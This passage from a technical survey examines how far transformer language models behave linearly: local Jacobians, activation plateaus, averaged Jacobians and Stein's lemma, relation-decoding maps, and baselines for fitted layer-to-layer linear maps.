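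The toy unit $y = u + \max(0,\, u + v - 4)$ has two regions. Where $u + v < 4$, it equals $u$ and its Jacobian is $(1, 0)$. Where $u + v > 4$, it equals $2u + v - 4$ and its Jacobian is $(2, 1)$. The Taylor approximation is exact for a step of any length that stays within one region. The Jacobian jumps at the boundary, so no finite $M$ works for steps that cross it. The least-squares map for this unit had the weights $(1.5, 0.25)$, which match neither region's Jacobian.

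The maximum number of regions grows exponentially with the network's depth. Sattelberg and colleagues note that in practice there are typically more non-empty regions than training examples, so nearly every example could have its own exact affine map. But these maps need not differ much. When the researchers grouped the regions of trained networks into clusters, the networks kept much of their performance.

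Current language models use smooth activation functions, such as Swish and GELU. Networks with these activations have no exactly affine regions and no sudden jumps in the Jacobian, so the Taylor bound applies to them in a way that it doesn't to ReLU networks.

### From one input to a dataset

Taylor's formula gives every input its own affine map. Around an input $h_0$ it is

$$f(h) \approx f(h_0) + J(h_0)(h - h_0),$$

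and both the matrix and the constant depend on $h_0$. A map fitted to a dataset has one matrix and one constant for everything. To get from the first to the second, the Jacobian would have to stay nearly constant over the whole area that the data occupy. Smoothness doesn't guarantee this. It only guarantees that there is some distance, possibly tiny, over which the Jacobian changes little.

The line $y = h$ approximates $\tanh(h)$ to within 0.0004 for inputs between −0.1 and 0.1. But the slope of $\tanh$ falls from 1 at an input of 0 to 0.01 at an input of 3, where the line gives 3 and the true value is 0.995. A linear approximation made at either input is accurate near that input but fails at the other. Whether one matrix can approximate a function across a real dataset therefore depends on how far apart the dataset's representations are and how much the Jacobian changes between them.

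### An exact linear system for one text

Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, constructs matrices that reproduce a language model's output for a given text with a relative error below $10^{-13}$. The models are from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families and have up to 14 billion parameters. Despite the small error, this property is different from local linearity.

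Golden uses the fact that every operation in these models can be written as $A(x)\,x$, an input-dependent matrix times the input. The parts of $A(x)$ that depend on the input are the attention weights, the scale factors in normalisation and the sigmoid in Swish. Golden runs the model on a text, freezes these parts at the values they took, and differentiates the model with them held fixed. The result, the detached Jacobian, has one matrix for each input token. Multiplying each token's embedding by its matrix and adding up the results gives the model's final representation.

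Freezing the sigmoid in a Swish unit gives a different linear function from Taylor's approximation. At an input of 2, the sigmoid is 0.881 and the output is 1.762. Freezing the sigmoid there gives $0.881x$, which is exact at 2. But the true slope at 2 is 1.091, because the sigmoid also rises as $x$ rises.

| Input | True output | Frozen sigmoid | Taylor around 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7616 | 1.7616 | 1.7616 |
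| 2.1 | 1.8709 | 1.8497 | 1.8707 |

After a step of 0.1, the frozen version's error is about 95 times that of the Taylor approximation. Golden (2025) says in an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, that the match holds only at the text used, not near it, so each new text needs new matrices. The word "locally" in that title is therefore easy to misread.

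The tiny error reflects the precision of the arithmetic. In the earlier version it was about $10^{-6}$ with 32-bit numbers and $10^{-3}$ with 16-bit numbers, as expected if the two calculations differ only by rounding. Exactness at one input is a weak requirement. For any nonzero input $x$ and any output $y$, the matrix $yx^\top / \|x\|^2$ turns $x$ into $y$ exactly, however nonlinear the function that produced $y$. Golden's matrices are more interesting because they come from the model's own operations. They split the output into contributions from each token, and their main output directions often correspond to plausible next words.

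Multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the input doesn't reproduce the output, as Golden also found. Normalisation helps to explain why. If an attention or feed-forward part normalises its input first, changing the length of the state leaves the part's output essentially unchanged. Multiplying the part's Jacobian by the state therefore gives essentially zero, whatever the part outputs. The ordinary Jacobian describes only how the output responds to changes in the input, so Taylor's formula also needs the term $f(h)$.

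### Plateaus and the usable distance

Researchers test how far a local approximation might reach in a trained model by moving a state away from its natural value and measuring how the output changes. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, did this in GPT-2 small with ten-token texts, changing the last token's state near the start of the network. In one experiment, they rotated the state in random directions without changing its length, and the output probabilities barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. When they started from random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real states, the output changed immediately. Real states therefore seem to sit on plateaus, where small disturbances have little effect on the output.

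They were testing the explanation that a model needs to suppress noise because it stores more features than it has dimensions, which makes the features interfere with one another. They also warn of a trivial explanation, that GPT-2 may simply behave strangely on states that no text produces. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built more realistic artificial states from the directions that a sparse autoencoder had learned, and found that they lacked the plateaus around real states. This didn't settle which explanation is right.

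Moving from one real state to another gives a better idea of what lies between the points in a dataset. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took two prompts and recorded the last token's state after the first layer, $A$ for the first prompt and $B$ for the second. They then replaced $A$ with $A + \alpha(B - A)$ for 50 values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and measured how far the final representation moved. If the rest of the network were affine, the distance would grow in proportion to $\alpha$.

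For three pairs of prompts with different meanings, the curve for the smallest Qwen2 model was flat, then jumped, then was flat again. One pair consisted of "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" as the last word. For three similar pairs, such as one where a cloud of mist became a cloud of dust, the curves were close to straight. A straight curve is consistent with linearity but doesn't prove it, because the output could move away at a steady rate along a curved path. The contrast between similar and different pairs was smaller in the larger Qwen2 models.

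Janiak and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts from English books, using Qwen2 and OLMo models of up to 7 billion parameters. The curves were nearly straight in untrained models and became steeper with training and with model size. Training therefore makes the network as a whole less linear along these paths. They report similar results for several other model families, except Gemma.

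They call the flat areas stable regions and argue that these are much larger than the polytopes of a ReLU network. Along the path between two different prompts, the output usually jumped once, while hundreds or thousands of gating units changed sign. Most of these sign changes evidently had little effect on the output, so counting polytopes would greatly exaggerate how often the function changes meaningfully.

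*Activation plateaus where and how they emerge*, a 2025 follow-up on GPT-2 Large, found that the plateaus became flatter, and the jumps between them sharper, with every additional layer between the altered state and the measurement. Holding the feed-forward outputs constant along the path removed the plateaus entirely, but holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. The plateaus also appeared in a version of the model without LayerNorm. The Jacobians of the feed-forward parts grew sharply at the boundaries between plateaus, so the local linear map changes most where the output jumps.

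On a plateau, the local approximation can be accurate for small changes but of little use for large ones. It predicts almost no change in the output, even past the boundary, where the output jumps. The usable distance depends on how far away the boundary is in the chosen direction and on how many layers the map spans. Heimersheim and Mendel put the typical distance between two early GPT-2 states at about 50, and a path between two unrelated prompts usually crosses a boundary.

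A fitted map can still do well in spite of plateaus. Consider

$$f(h) = h - \frac{\sin(2\pi h)}{2\pi}, \qquad f'(h) = 1 - \cos(2\pi h).$$

At every whole number, the slope is 0 and $f(h) = h$. If the dataset contains only whole numbers, the line $y = h$ fits perfectly, even though the local approximation at every data point predicts no change at all. The function climbs between the data points, where there is no data to test the fitted line. Gupta and colleagues found that natural text leaves similar gaps between the days of the week. Evidence of fitted linearity is therefore not evidence of local linearity, or vice versa.

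### Do Jacobians agree between blocks or inputs?

A single linear map would be easier to defend if the Jacobian were similar for every input. Much of the available evidence instead compares the Jacobians of different blocks for the same input.

Li and Papyan (2024), in *Residual Alignment*, studied image classifiers with residual blocks. They took the Jacobian of each block's update, without the identity matrix, and computed its singular value decomposition, $J = USV^\top$. The columns of $V$ are input directions, the columns of $U$ are the output directions to which they go, and the diagonal entries of $S$, the singular values, say how much each is stretched. To compare blocks $i$ and $j$, they calculated

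$$U_j^\top J_i V_j$$

with the top 30 directions of block $j$. If this matrix is close to diagonal, both blocks stretch the same directions and send them to the same places.

In trained networks it was close to diagonal for almost every pair of blocks. The top input and output directions also matched each other, so successive blocks kept pushing in the same directions, and an image's representations moved along a nearly straight line in steps of equal length. This alignment was absent before training and in networks trained without the connections that carry a block's input around it. Li and Papyan trained with strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights that strengthens the effect. They caution that their results are for training images and that other inputs may behave differently. When they measured the Jacobians on the boundary between classes, for example, the growth pattern of the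 singular values changed.

*Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (Aubry, Meng et al., 2024) applied the same test to more than 30 language models. The top directions of the blocks again lined up after training, most strongly between neighbouring layers. The average strength of the alignment correlated with the models' scores on standard benchmarks ($R^2$ of 0.8), more strongly than parameter count or depth did. Since training increases both alignment and accuracy, the correlation doesn't show that one causes the other.

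They also report that the path of a token's states through the layers becomes straighter with training. Their score is 1 for a perfectly straight path, and it averaged 4.25 in trained models and 6.54 in untrained ones. For comparison, 32 steps in mutually perpendicular directions would score $\sqrt{32} \approx 5.7$, so the trained paths are still far from straight. Even perfectly straight paths would not imply a linear map, because a function could move each state along a straight line in a different direction without any single matrix describing the result.

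Aubry and colleagues explain the straighter paths by writing a block's effect as $x^{\ell} = (I + J^{\ell})\,x^{\ell-1}$ under certain assumptions. This replaces the block's update with its Jacobian times the state, the substitution that fails in Golden's tests. The explanation may hold in an idealised model, but the measured alignment doesn't depend on it.

Their comparisons between tokens are more relevant to whether a single linear map could be shared. They found strong alignment across the tokens of a prompt for each token's effect on its own next state, but the alignment for effects on other tokens varied from pair to pair. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) compares Jacobians from different inputs at the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. The overlap between their main output directions reached about 0.8 in early and late layers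 and was weaker in between. The sampled inputs were related in meaning, such as prompts about dogs, so unrelated text might well give lower values. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) reports that small linear models capture local behaviour across depth increasingly well as language models grow, whereas the curves of Janiak and colleagues became less linear with size. These findings are compatible because the first concerns small changes around one run and the second concerns long paths between prompts.

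Identical Jacobians at every data point imply a single affine map only if the Jacobian is also constant between the points. In the example with whole numbers, the slope is 0 at every point, but the values keep rising from one point to the next.

### Full Jacobians of Llama, OLMo and Gemma

*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, May 2026) reports the most detailed measurements so far of Jacobians in large models. Fernando and Guitchounts recorded the last token's state at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B for 1,000 Wikipedia texts, then computed the full Jacobian of every block, including the identity matrix from the residual connection.

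Subtracting the identity from Llama's Jacobians left up to 96% of their Frobenius norm in early layers and about 52% in late layers. Early blocks can therefore change small perturbations drastically, despite the residual connection. In an untrained copy of OLMo, by contrast, the Jacobians after the first layer were nearly symmetric and close to the identity.

Fernando and Guitchounts then multiplied the Jacobians together to follow a perturbation through the whole network. They summarised the product by its effective rank,

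$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k^2}{\sum_m \sigma_m^2},$$

where the $\sigma_k$ are the singular values. If $r$ directions are stretched equally and all others vanish, the effective rank is $r$. For Llama, it was about 436 for the last block alone but only 6.7 for all 32 blocks, although the stream has 4,096 dimensions. Gemma's was 5.9 over 42 blocks. OLMo's fell from about 326 before training to about 42 at the end of it, so the concentration is mostly a result of training.

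They conclude that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 input directions survive to the final layer, but effective rank doesn't quite support this. A low effective rank means that a few directions are amplified far more than the rest, which may still reach the final layer. For example, a matrix that stretches one direction by a factor of 10 and leaves a second unchanged is invertible, so it loses nothing. Its effective rank is still only 1.06, because squaring the singular values gives the larger one about 99% of the weight.

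Fernando and Guitchounts's results also seem to conflict with those of Aubry and colleagues, but the disagreement may come from the method. Fernando and Guitchounts found that the main output directions of one block overlapped with the main input directions of the next by only about 1.6%, which is what random directions would give. They kept the identity matrix and tested whether one block's output directions feed the next block's input directions, while Aubry and colleagues left it out and tested whether two blocks stretch the same directions. The two studies also used different texts and treated attention differently.

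The main limitation is that Fernando and Guitchounts recorded each state in its full text but differentiated the block as if that token were alone. A lone token's attention weight on itself is always 1. In the full text, the token may attend mostly to earlier tokens, and a small change to its state also changes its attention weights. The single-token Jacobian therefore exaggerates the token's direct effect on itself through attention and omits the change in attention weights. As a result, the product of these Jacobians over 32 blocks is not the derivative of Llama's computation on the text, and the effective rank in context could be higher or lower than 6.7.

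## What do local derivatives become when they are averaged over many inputs?

Every input has its own Jacobian, so one way to get a single matrix for a pair of layers is to average the Jacobians over many inputs. This mean is computed from the network's derivatives, whereas a least-squares map needs only pairs of states. The two matrices are equal in a special case but can differ widely.

### The averaged Jacobian

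In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues define the averaged Jacobian of layer $\ell$ as

$$\bar J_\ell = E\left[\frac{\partial h_L(t')}{\partial h_\ell(t)}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

The average covers 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens that resemble a model's training text and, within each prompt, all pairs of a position $t$ at layer $\ell$ and a position $t' \ge t$ at the final layer $L$. The computation runs the model on a prompt, picks one unit of the final state and propagates its derivative backwards from all positions at once. This gives one row of the matrix, and repeating the step for every other unit gives the rest. Apart from a constant factor, this procedure gives every pair of positions equal weight. A prompt of 128 tokens has 8,256 such pairs, of which only 128 have $t' = t$, so nearly all of the pairs concern effects on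 later tokens.

The Jacobian for a single prompt reflects both how a state tends to affect the model's output across contexts and how the model uses that state in this particular context. Gurnee and colleagues average Jacobians over many prompts to isolate the general tendency, and they use the average to translate middle-layer states into words.

Some Jacobians are much larger than the rest and could dominate the mean. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also tried taking the median of each entry, leaving out extreme prompts, and holding the attention weights fixed while differentiating. These changes had little effect on the word readouts. Averaging over just ten prompts was enough to beat two rival methods.

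Suppose $u^\top h_L$ is the model's score for some token. In one context, a small step $d$ at layer $\ell$ changes the score by $u^\top J d$. The average of this change over contexts is exactly $u^\top \bar J d$, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. Among small steps of the same length, a step along $\bar J^\top u$ therefore raises the average score most, as *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) points out.

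The best direction on average can be a poor one in every context. Suppose the score's gradient is $(1, 0.1)$ in one context and $(-1, 0.1)$ in another. The averaged gradient is $(0, 0.1)$, because the first coordinate's strong effects have opposite signs and cancel. The property also concerns only small steps, so it does not establish whether $\bar J h$ is a good prediction of the final state.

### When the average derivative equals the least-squares slope

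For prediction, it is natural to compare the average derivative with the least-squares map. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) connects the two through Stein's lemma. If the inputs follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution, the average derivative equals the least-squares slope.

Take one input $x$ with probability density $p$, mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and a smooth function $f$ that doesn't grow too fast. Integration by parts moves the derivative from $f$ to $p$:

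$$E[f'(x)] = \int f'(x)\,p(x)\,dx = -\int f(x)\,p'(x)\,dx.$$

The boundary term is zero because $f(x)p(x)$ vanishes far from the mean. A Gaussian density satisfies

$$p'(x) = -\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma^2}\,p(x),$$

and substituting this gives

$$E[f'(x)] = \frac{E[f(x)(x-\mu)]}{\sigma^2} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f(x),x)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}.$$

The right-hand side is the least-squares slope. The same steps for a vector $h$ give $E[J(h)] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$, which is the matrix $W$ of the least-squares map.

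The proof does not require $f$ to be close to linear. For example, if $f(x) = x^3$ and $x$ is standard normal, the average derivative is $E[3x^2] = 3$ and the least-squares slope is also $E[x^4] = 3$. However, the line $y = 3x$ explains only 9 of the total variance of 15 in $x^3$, which gives an $R^2$ of 0.6.

For other distributions there is a correction. Write the relative slope of the density as its Gaussian value plus a remainder $r$:

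$$\frac{p'(x)}{p(x)} = -\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma^2} + r(x).$$

Going through the same steps again gives, in the vector case,

$$W - E[J(h)] = E\left[\left(f(h) - E[f(h)]\right) r(h)^\top\right].$$

The right-hand side is zero if either the inputs are Gaussian or the function is affine, so the two slopes can differ only when neither is true.

Now let $x$ be drawn with equal probability from one of two normal distributions, centred at −1 and 1, each with variance 0.25. The overall variance is 1.25, so the average derivative of $x^3$ is $3 \cdot 1.25 = 3.75$. The average of $x^4$ is 2.6875, so the least-squares slope is $2.6875/1.25 = 2.15$. For this mixture, $r(x) = 4\tanh(4x) - 3.2x$, and the correction is $7 - 8.6 = -1.6$, which equals the least-squares slope minus the average derivative.

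| Inputs | Average derivative | Least-squares slope | $R^2$ with average derivative | $R^2$ with least-squares slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 3 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Two clusters | 3.75 | 2.15 | 0.33 | 0.74 |

The gap arises because the two methods weight the inputs differently. The least-squares slope is itself a weighted average of $f'(x)$, with weights

$$w(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\int_x^\infty (s-\mu)\,p(s)\,ds.$$

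For a Gaussian, $w$ equals the density $p$. For the two clusters, $w(0)$ is about 0.40 while $p(0)$ is about 0.11, so the nearly empty region between the clusters counts almost four times as much in the least-squares slope as in the average derivative. The cube is flat there, which lowers the least-squares slope.

If a function instead rises mainly between clusters, the average derivative is too small. In the extreme case, the earlier example with whole-number data, the average derivative is 0 even though a line fits perfectly. Researchers have found plateaus around real states in language models, which suggests that averaged Jacobians may have this problem too.

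### The rest of the context

Stein's lemma applies to functions of $h$ alone, but a transformer's final state also depends on the states of other tokens. The average derivative and the least-squares slope can therefore differ even when the variables are Gaussian and the function is linear. For example, suppose $y = h + c$, where $c$ stands for the context. Let $h$ and $c$ be jointly Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let their correlation be 0.5. The derivative of $y$ with respect to $h$ is 1 everywhere, but the least-squares slope is 1.5 because a high $h$ usually comes with a high $c$.

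The derivative measures the effect of changing $h$ while the context stays fixed, whereas the least-squares slope also includes what $h$ reveals about the context. Yan and colleagues treat the final state as a function of $h$ alone, so their theorem concerns the slope of the average outcome for each $h$. In the example, that slope is 1.5, while backpropagation through the network gives 1. Gurnee and colleagues use Stein's lemma only to motivate a related method, and they mention both problems: real activations are not Gaussian, and the output depends on more than one state.

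The number 1.5 is better for predicting the final state from $h$ because it reflects the correlation, but 1 is the right number for predicting the effect of an intervention on $h$.

### The errors in Qwen3-8B

Yan and colleagues split the error of the averaged Jacobian into two parts: the error that even the best linear map makes, and the error from the difference between that map's slope and the averaged Jacobian. In Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, both parts shrank as the source layer got closer to the output. They think this explains why word readouts from the averaged Jacobian fail in early layers. The explanation is plausible, but the trend is weak evidence for it, because almost any linear method would do better near the output, where there is less computation left to approximate.

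They then add the two parts to get a total:

$$E\left\|f(h) - E[f(h)] - W(h-\mu)\right\|^2 + \|W - \bar J\|_F^2.$$

This sum isn't meaningful as an error, because the first term is in squared units of the output and the second is in squared units of output per unit of input. With the cube and the two clusters, the terms are 2.02 and 2.56, for a total of 4.58. Multiplying all the inputs by 10 makes the slopes ten times smaller but leaves the predictions the same, so the second term drops to 0.026 and the total to 2.04.

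The correct second term weights the difference in slopes by the covariance of the inputs:

$$\mathrm{tr}\left[(W - \bar J)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)\,(W - \bar J)^\top\right].$$

The two terms then add up exactly to the mean squared error of predicting with the average derivative, because the errors of the least-squares map have zero covariance with $h$. For the cube, the total is $2.02 + 2.56 \cdot 1.25 = 5.22$ on either scale. The weighting could matter a great deal in real models. In the GPT-2 block that Whipp studied, for example, the inputs are spread so unevenly that the same difference in slopes could add very little error in one direction and a very large error in another.

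### A few strong pairs of positions

Yan and colleagues also examined which pairs of positions contribute most to the average. They define the energy of a pair $(t, t')$ as the squared size of the derivative of the final state at $t'$ with respect to the state at $t$. Total energy fell with depth, and a small share of the pairs accounted for most of it, especially in later layers. Some high-energy pairs linked a position to itself or to a close neighbour. Others involved a few positions that influenced many later ones or were influenced by many earlier ones. Yan and colleagues associate the first pattern with predicting the next token and the second with broader concepts.

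If the weaker pairs contribute mainly noise, leaving them out should improve the readouts. To test this, Yan and colleagues built averaged Jacobians from 200 Wikipedia texts and kept only some of the pairs. They used six tasks in which the model must infer an unstated intermediate concept. For each prompt, they counted the combinations of layer and position at which this concept was among the ten highest-ranked words. They also counted how many consecutive layers, counting back from the last, ranked the correct next token first. The table shows the averages over the six tasks.

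| Pairs kept | Places showing the concept | Layers showing the next token |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18.71 | 0.94 |
| Strongest 50% | 18.60 | 0.98 |
| Strongest 20% | 22.14 | 1.00 |
| Strongest 10% | 22.00 | 1.00 |
| Strongest 1% | 16.45 | 0.98 |
| Same position only | 17.07 | 1.00 |
| All except same position | 15.02 | 0.63 |

Keeping the strongest 10 to 20% raised the concept count by about 18%. Results improved clearly on tasks about the order of arithmetic operations but got slightly worse on questions that need several steps of reasoning. Yan and colleagues tested only one model, report no error margins, and describe the work as unfinished.

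The last two rows don't fit the proposed division of labour very well. Pairs with $t' = t$ retained 91% of the concept count on their own, although concepts were expected to depend on special positions elsewhere. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't separate the two patterns.

The gain from filtering also doesn't support the least-squares interpretation. Stein's lemma requires an average over the whole distribution, and selecting Jacobians by their size breaks the equality. If a filtered average gives better readouts, this is probably because of which Jacobians reinforce each other.

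### What survives the averaging

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation of that kind. It rejects the argument from Stein's lemma because hidden states in transformers are heavy-tailed, with a few activations orders of magnitude larger than the rest. This objection removes the guarantee that the two slopes agree, but they could still be close wherever the network is nearly affine.

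They also object that a mean Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians it averages. For example, a quarter turn to the left and a quarter turn to the right both preserve the length of every vector, but their mean is the zero matrix. Ostrow and colleagues illustrated the mismatch in practice by plotting the 100 largest singular values of individual and mean Jacobians from the middle to the final layer of four open language models.

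Their own account starts with a direction $v$ at layer $\ell$. Let $K_{c,\tau}$ be the Jacobian in context $c$ from one position to the final state $\tau$ tokens later. They define three quantities:

$$a = E_{c,\tau}\|K_{c,\tau}v\|, \qquad \rho_\tau = \frac{E_c\|E_\tau K_{c,\tau}v\|}{E_{c,\tau}\|K_{c,\tau}v\|}, \qquad \rho_c = \frac{\|E_{c,\tau}K_{c,\tau}v\|}{E_c\|E_\tau K_{c,\tau}v\|}.$$

The magnitude $a$ is the average size of the effect. The lag coherence $\rho_\tau$ is 1 if the effect points the same way at every later position and falls towards 0 if effects at different positions cancel. The context coherence $\rho_c$ measures cancellation between contexts in the same way. The product of the three is $\|\bar J v\|$, the strength of the averaged Jacobian's response to $v$.

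Suppose a step along $v$ has the effect $(4, 0)$ one token later in both contexts. Two tokens later, the effect is $(0, 3)$ in the first context and $(0, -3)$ in the second. The average length of these four effects is $a = 3.5$. Averaging over positions gives $(2, 1.5)$ in the first context and $(2, -1.5)$ in the second, both of length 2.5, so $\rho_\tau = 2.5/3.5 \approx 0.71$. Averaging these two vectors gives $(2, 0)$, so $\rho_c = 2/2.5 = 0.8$. The product $a \rho_\tau \rho_c$ is 2, the length of the final average.

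The averaged Jacobian therefore responds most to directions whose effects are large, steady across positions and consistent across contexts. This follows from averaging and would hold for any collection of matrices. None of these three properties depends on how much the states vary along a direction $v$, which helps to explain why the directions that stand out in $\bar J$ may account for little of the variance in a layer. Gurnee and colleagues found that the directions their method links to words account for at most 10% of the variance.

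### Tests on a hidden Markov task

Ostrow and colleagues tested whether these quantities can predict what an averaged Jacobian will pick out in a trained network. They used a hidden Markov model, a process whose hidden states change randomly and only sometimes show up in the data. The model had three hidden variables, each with its states arranged in a ring. At each step, a variable either moves around the ring at a set speed, with some random drift, or jumps to a random state. A variable's persistence is its probability of not jumping. Some tokens reveal all the states and the others reveal nothing, so accurate prediction requires keeping information from the last revealing token.

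Ostrow and colleagues derived the three quantities for the optimal predictor, which updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. In the simplest case, with no movement or drift, a revealed state's influence on later beliefs shrinks by a factor equal to the persistence $\lambda$ at each step and ends at the next reveal. If $\varepsilon$ is the probability of a reveal, the expected total influence is

$$\frac{\lambda r}{1-r}, \qquad r = \lambda(1-\varepsilon).$$

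With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a persistence of 0.8 gives 2.1 and a value of 0.95 gives 5.6, so the averaged Jacobian should respond more strongly to the more persistent variable.

They trained two-layer transformers on the task and checked whether the averaged Jacobian ranked the three variables in the predicted order:

- **Magnitude.** With persistences of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, the order was correct at both layers for every random start.
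- **Lag coherence.** On rings of eight states, the variables moved by 0, 2 or 4 states per step. A variable that moves 4 states makes a half turn each time, so its effects alternate in sign and cancel. The order was correct for every random start at one layer and for all but one at the other.
- **Context coherence.** A visible key sometimes indicated that the next revealed state was inverted, which reversed the effect of the same token. The order was again correct, but the results were noisier.

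In the last test, the optimal predictor's context coherence is 0 for a variable that is inverted half the time, but the transformers' was much higher. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that transformers may be biased towards features that work the same way in every context.

Ostrow and colleagues also predicted the persistence at which two variables should swap places in the ranking. The predictions were exact for the optimal predictor and off by up to about 0.07 for the transformers. These results are fairly strong because the predictions were derived without using the trained networks. However, they tested only small models on an easy task, and nobody knows what corresponds to persistence or speed in a large language model. Their formula for the average also starts one token after the source, so it leaves out the effect of a position on itself, which accounted for much of the result in Yan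 and colleagues' experiment.

### Averaging within one relation

If contexts that use a state differently cancel out, an average over similar contexts should preserve more. Three years earlier, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, had averaged Jacobians over prompts that all expressed the same relation. One relation was which instrument a musician plays. The input $s$ is the state at the last token of the subject, such as "Miles Davis", at a middle layer. The output is the final state from which the model predicts "trumpet". If $F$ is the network's own computation between them, the approximation is

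$$F(s) \approx \beta W s + b, \qquad W = E[J_i], \qquad b = E[F(s_i) - J_i s_i],$$

where the averages run over eight example subjects $s_i$ and $\beta$ is a scale factor. With $\beta = 1$, this is the average of eight Taylor approximations. Unlike the averaged Jacobian of Gurnee and colleagues, it includes a constant term.

Hernandez and colleagues tested the approximation on 47 relations with more than 10,000 facts, mostly using GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They kept only the facts that the model already knew and measured faithfulness, the share of new subjects for which the approximation gave the same top token as the full model. Faithfulness was above 50% for 48% of the relations. The approximation failed on others. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, for example, but no linear method got above 6% faithfulness on that relation. The worst failures involved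 names of people or companies, perhaps because so many answers are possible.

Mean faithfulness over all the relations rose from 43% with the plain Taylor average to 59% at $\beta = 2.25$, the value that Hernandez and colleagues chose for GPT-J. To find out why faithfulness rose, they followed the model's actual Jacobian along the straight line from one subject's state to another's and compared the total change with the prediction from $W$. The actual change was 2.5 times as large as predicted for athletes' sports, 3.1 times for the category an object belongs to, 4.2 times for capital cities and 4.3 times for the birthplaces that names suggest.

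One would expect this pattern if real states sit on plateaus and the output changes mostly between them. The Jacobians at the example subjects would then miss the steep part, as in the whole-number example. Hernandez and colleagues instead mention normalisation, which makes the size of a change hard to estimate. The two explanations are compatible, and there is no decisive test of either.

The approximation did better than a linear regression trained on the same eight examples, but this is weak evidence about least-squares maps in general, because eight examples are far too few to determine a matrix with thousands of columns, while a single Jacobian gives every entry.

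Hernandez and colleagues also used the maps to change the model's answers. They used an approximate inverse of $W$, keeping only its largest singular values, to compute an edit to a subject's state that should produce a different answer. On average, 81% of these edits produced the intended answer, which is good evidence that $W$ captures directions the model uses. The edits often worked even for relations where the maps' predictions were less faithful.

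### Later results on relations

*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler et al., 2026) found a similar spread in OLMo-3-7B, with faithfulness of 87.5% for capital cities and 7.5% for people's fathers. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the layer and $\beta$ for each relation were chosen on the same subjects used for scoring. The method also checks only the first token of an answer, so some successes don't show that the map found the full answer. When asked where someone studied, the model began its answer with "University" for 54 of 91 people, and a map could match that without identifying any particular university.

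Rohweder and colleagues explain the need for $\beta$ by rewriting the approximation as

$$E\left[F(s_i) + \beta J_i(s - s_i)\right].$$

The first term, called the anchor, is the same for every subject. At $\beta = 1$ it dominates, so the map returns much the same answer for every subject. An underestimated slope would have this effect. A larger $\beta$ gives more weight to the part that depends on the subject.

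They then exchanged terms between maps. For 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city, the map for capitals got 12 right. It still got 12 right when they replaced its subject-dependent term with the one from the map for largest cities. The anchor alone got none. The reverse exchange worked less well, reducing the number of correct largest cities from 12 to 8. For 24 athletes, exchanging terms between the maps for sport and playing position changed each score by no more than two. In these cases, the averaged derivative seems to carry information about the subject in general, while the constant seems to determine which attribute the map outputs.

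Rohweder and colleagues could also predict which relations would work without using the relations themselves. They averaged Jacobians over prompts of the form "X is known for" and checked how highly the averaged Jacobian ranked the model's answer. Over 28 relations, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness in OLMo, and between 0.43 and 0.69 in six other models. They conclude that success depends largely on how prominent the answer already is in the subject's representation.

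Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, found that relation maps overlap. They could compress a collection of maps heavily with little loss of accuracy, and the maps captured recurring coarse properties more than distinct relations. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, call averaged Jacobians a crude approximation and instead train a probe to match the model's output probabilities. On four datasets, they found that linearity varied with the model, the layer and the wording of the relation. Hernandez and colleagues had seen little effect of wording in GPT-J, where four ways of asking for a capital city gave faithfulness between 84% and 87%, but they tried alternative wordings for only four relations.

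## How well does one fixed linear map predict a later layer from an earlier one?

A fitted linear map usually predicts nearly all the variance in a transformer layer from the layer before it. Most of this accuracy comes from the part of the residual stream that the block does not change. Results vary much more when researchers predict only what the block adds, or when they replace the block with the fitted map.

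### The procedure and its baselines

Researchers fit the least-squares map to pairs of states from one set of texts and calculate $R^2$ on another. The held-out data should come from separate texts, because tokens within one text resemble each other.

The result is easier to interpret next to the scores of simpler predictions. The usual baselines are predicting the mean for every token, which gives an $R^2$ of 0; copying the earlier state unchanged; and applying the best rotation to it. The table shows how they perform when the earlier layer has two independent units with mean 0 and equal variance.

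| Change between the layers | Copying | Best rotation | Best linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every state shrinks to a third of its length | −3 | −3 | 1 |
| Every state turns by 90 degrees | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| The first unit doubles and the second halves | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
| The layer adds an unrelated vector with a tenth of the variance | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

In the last row, the linear map scores 0.91, but it does no better than copying the earlier layer. This score would be more informative if copying had failed.

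### Early results from GPT-2 and BERT

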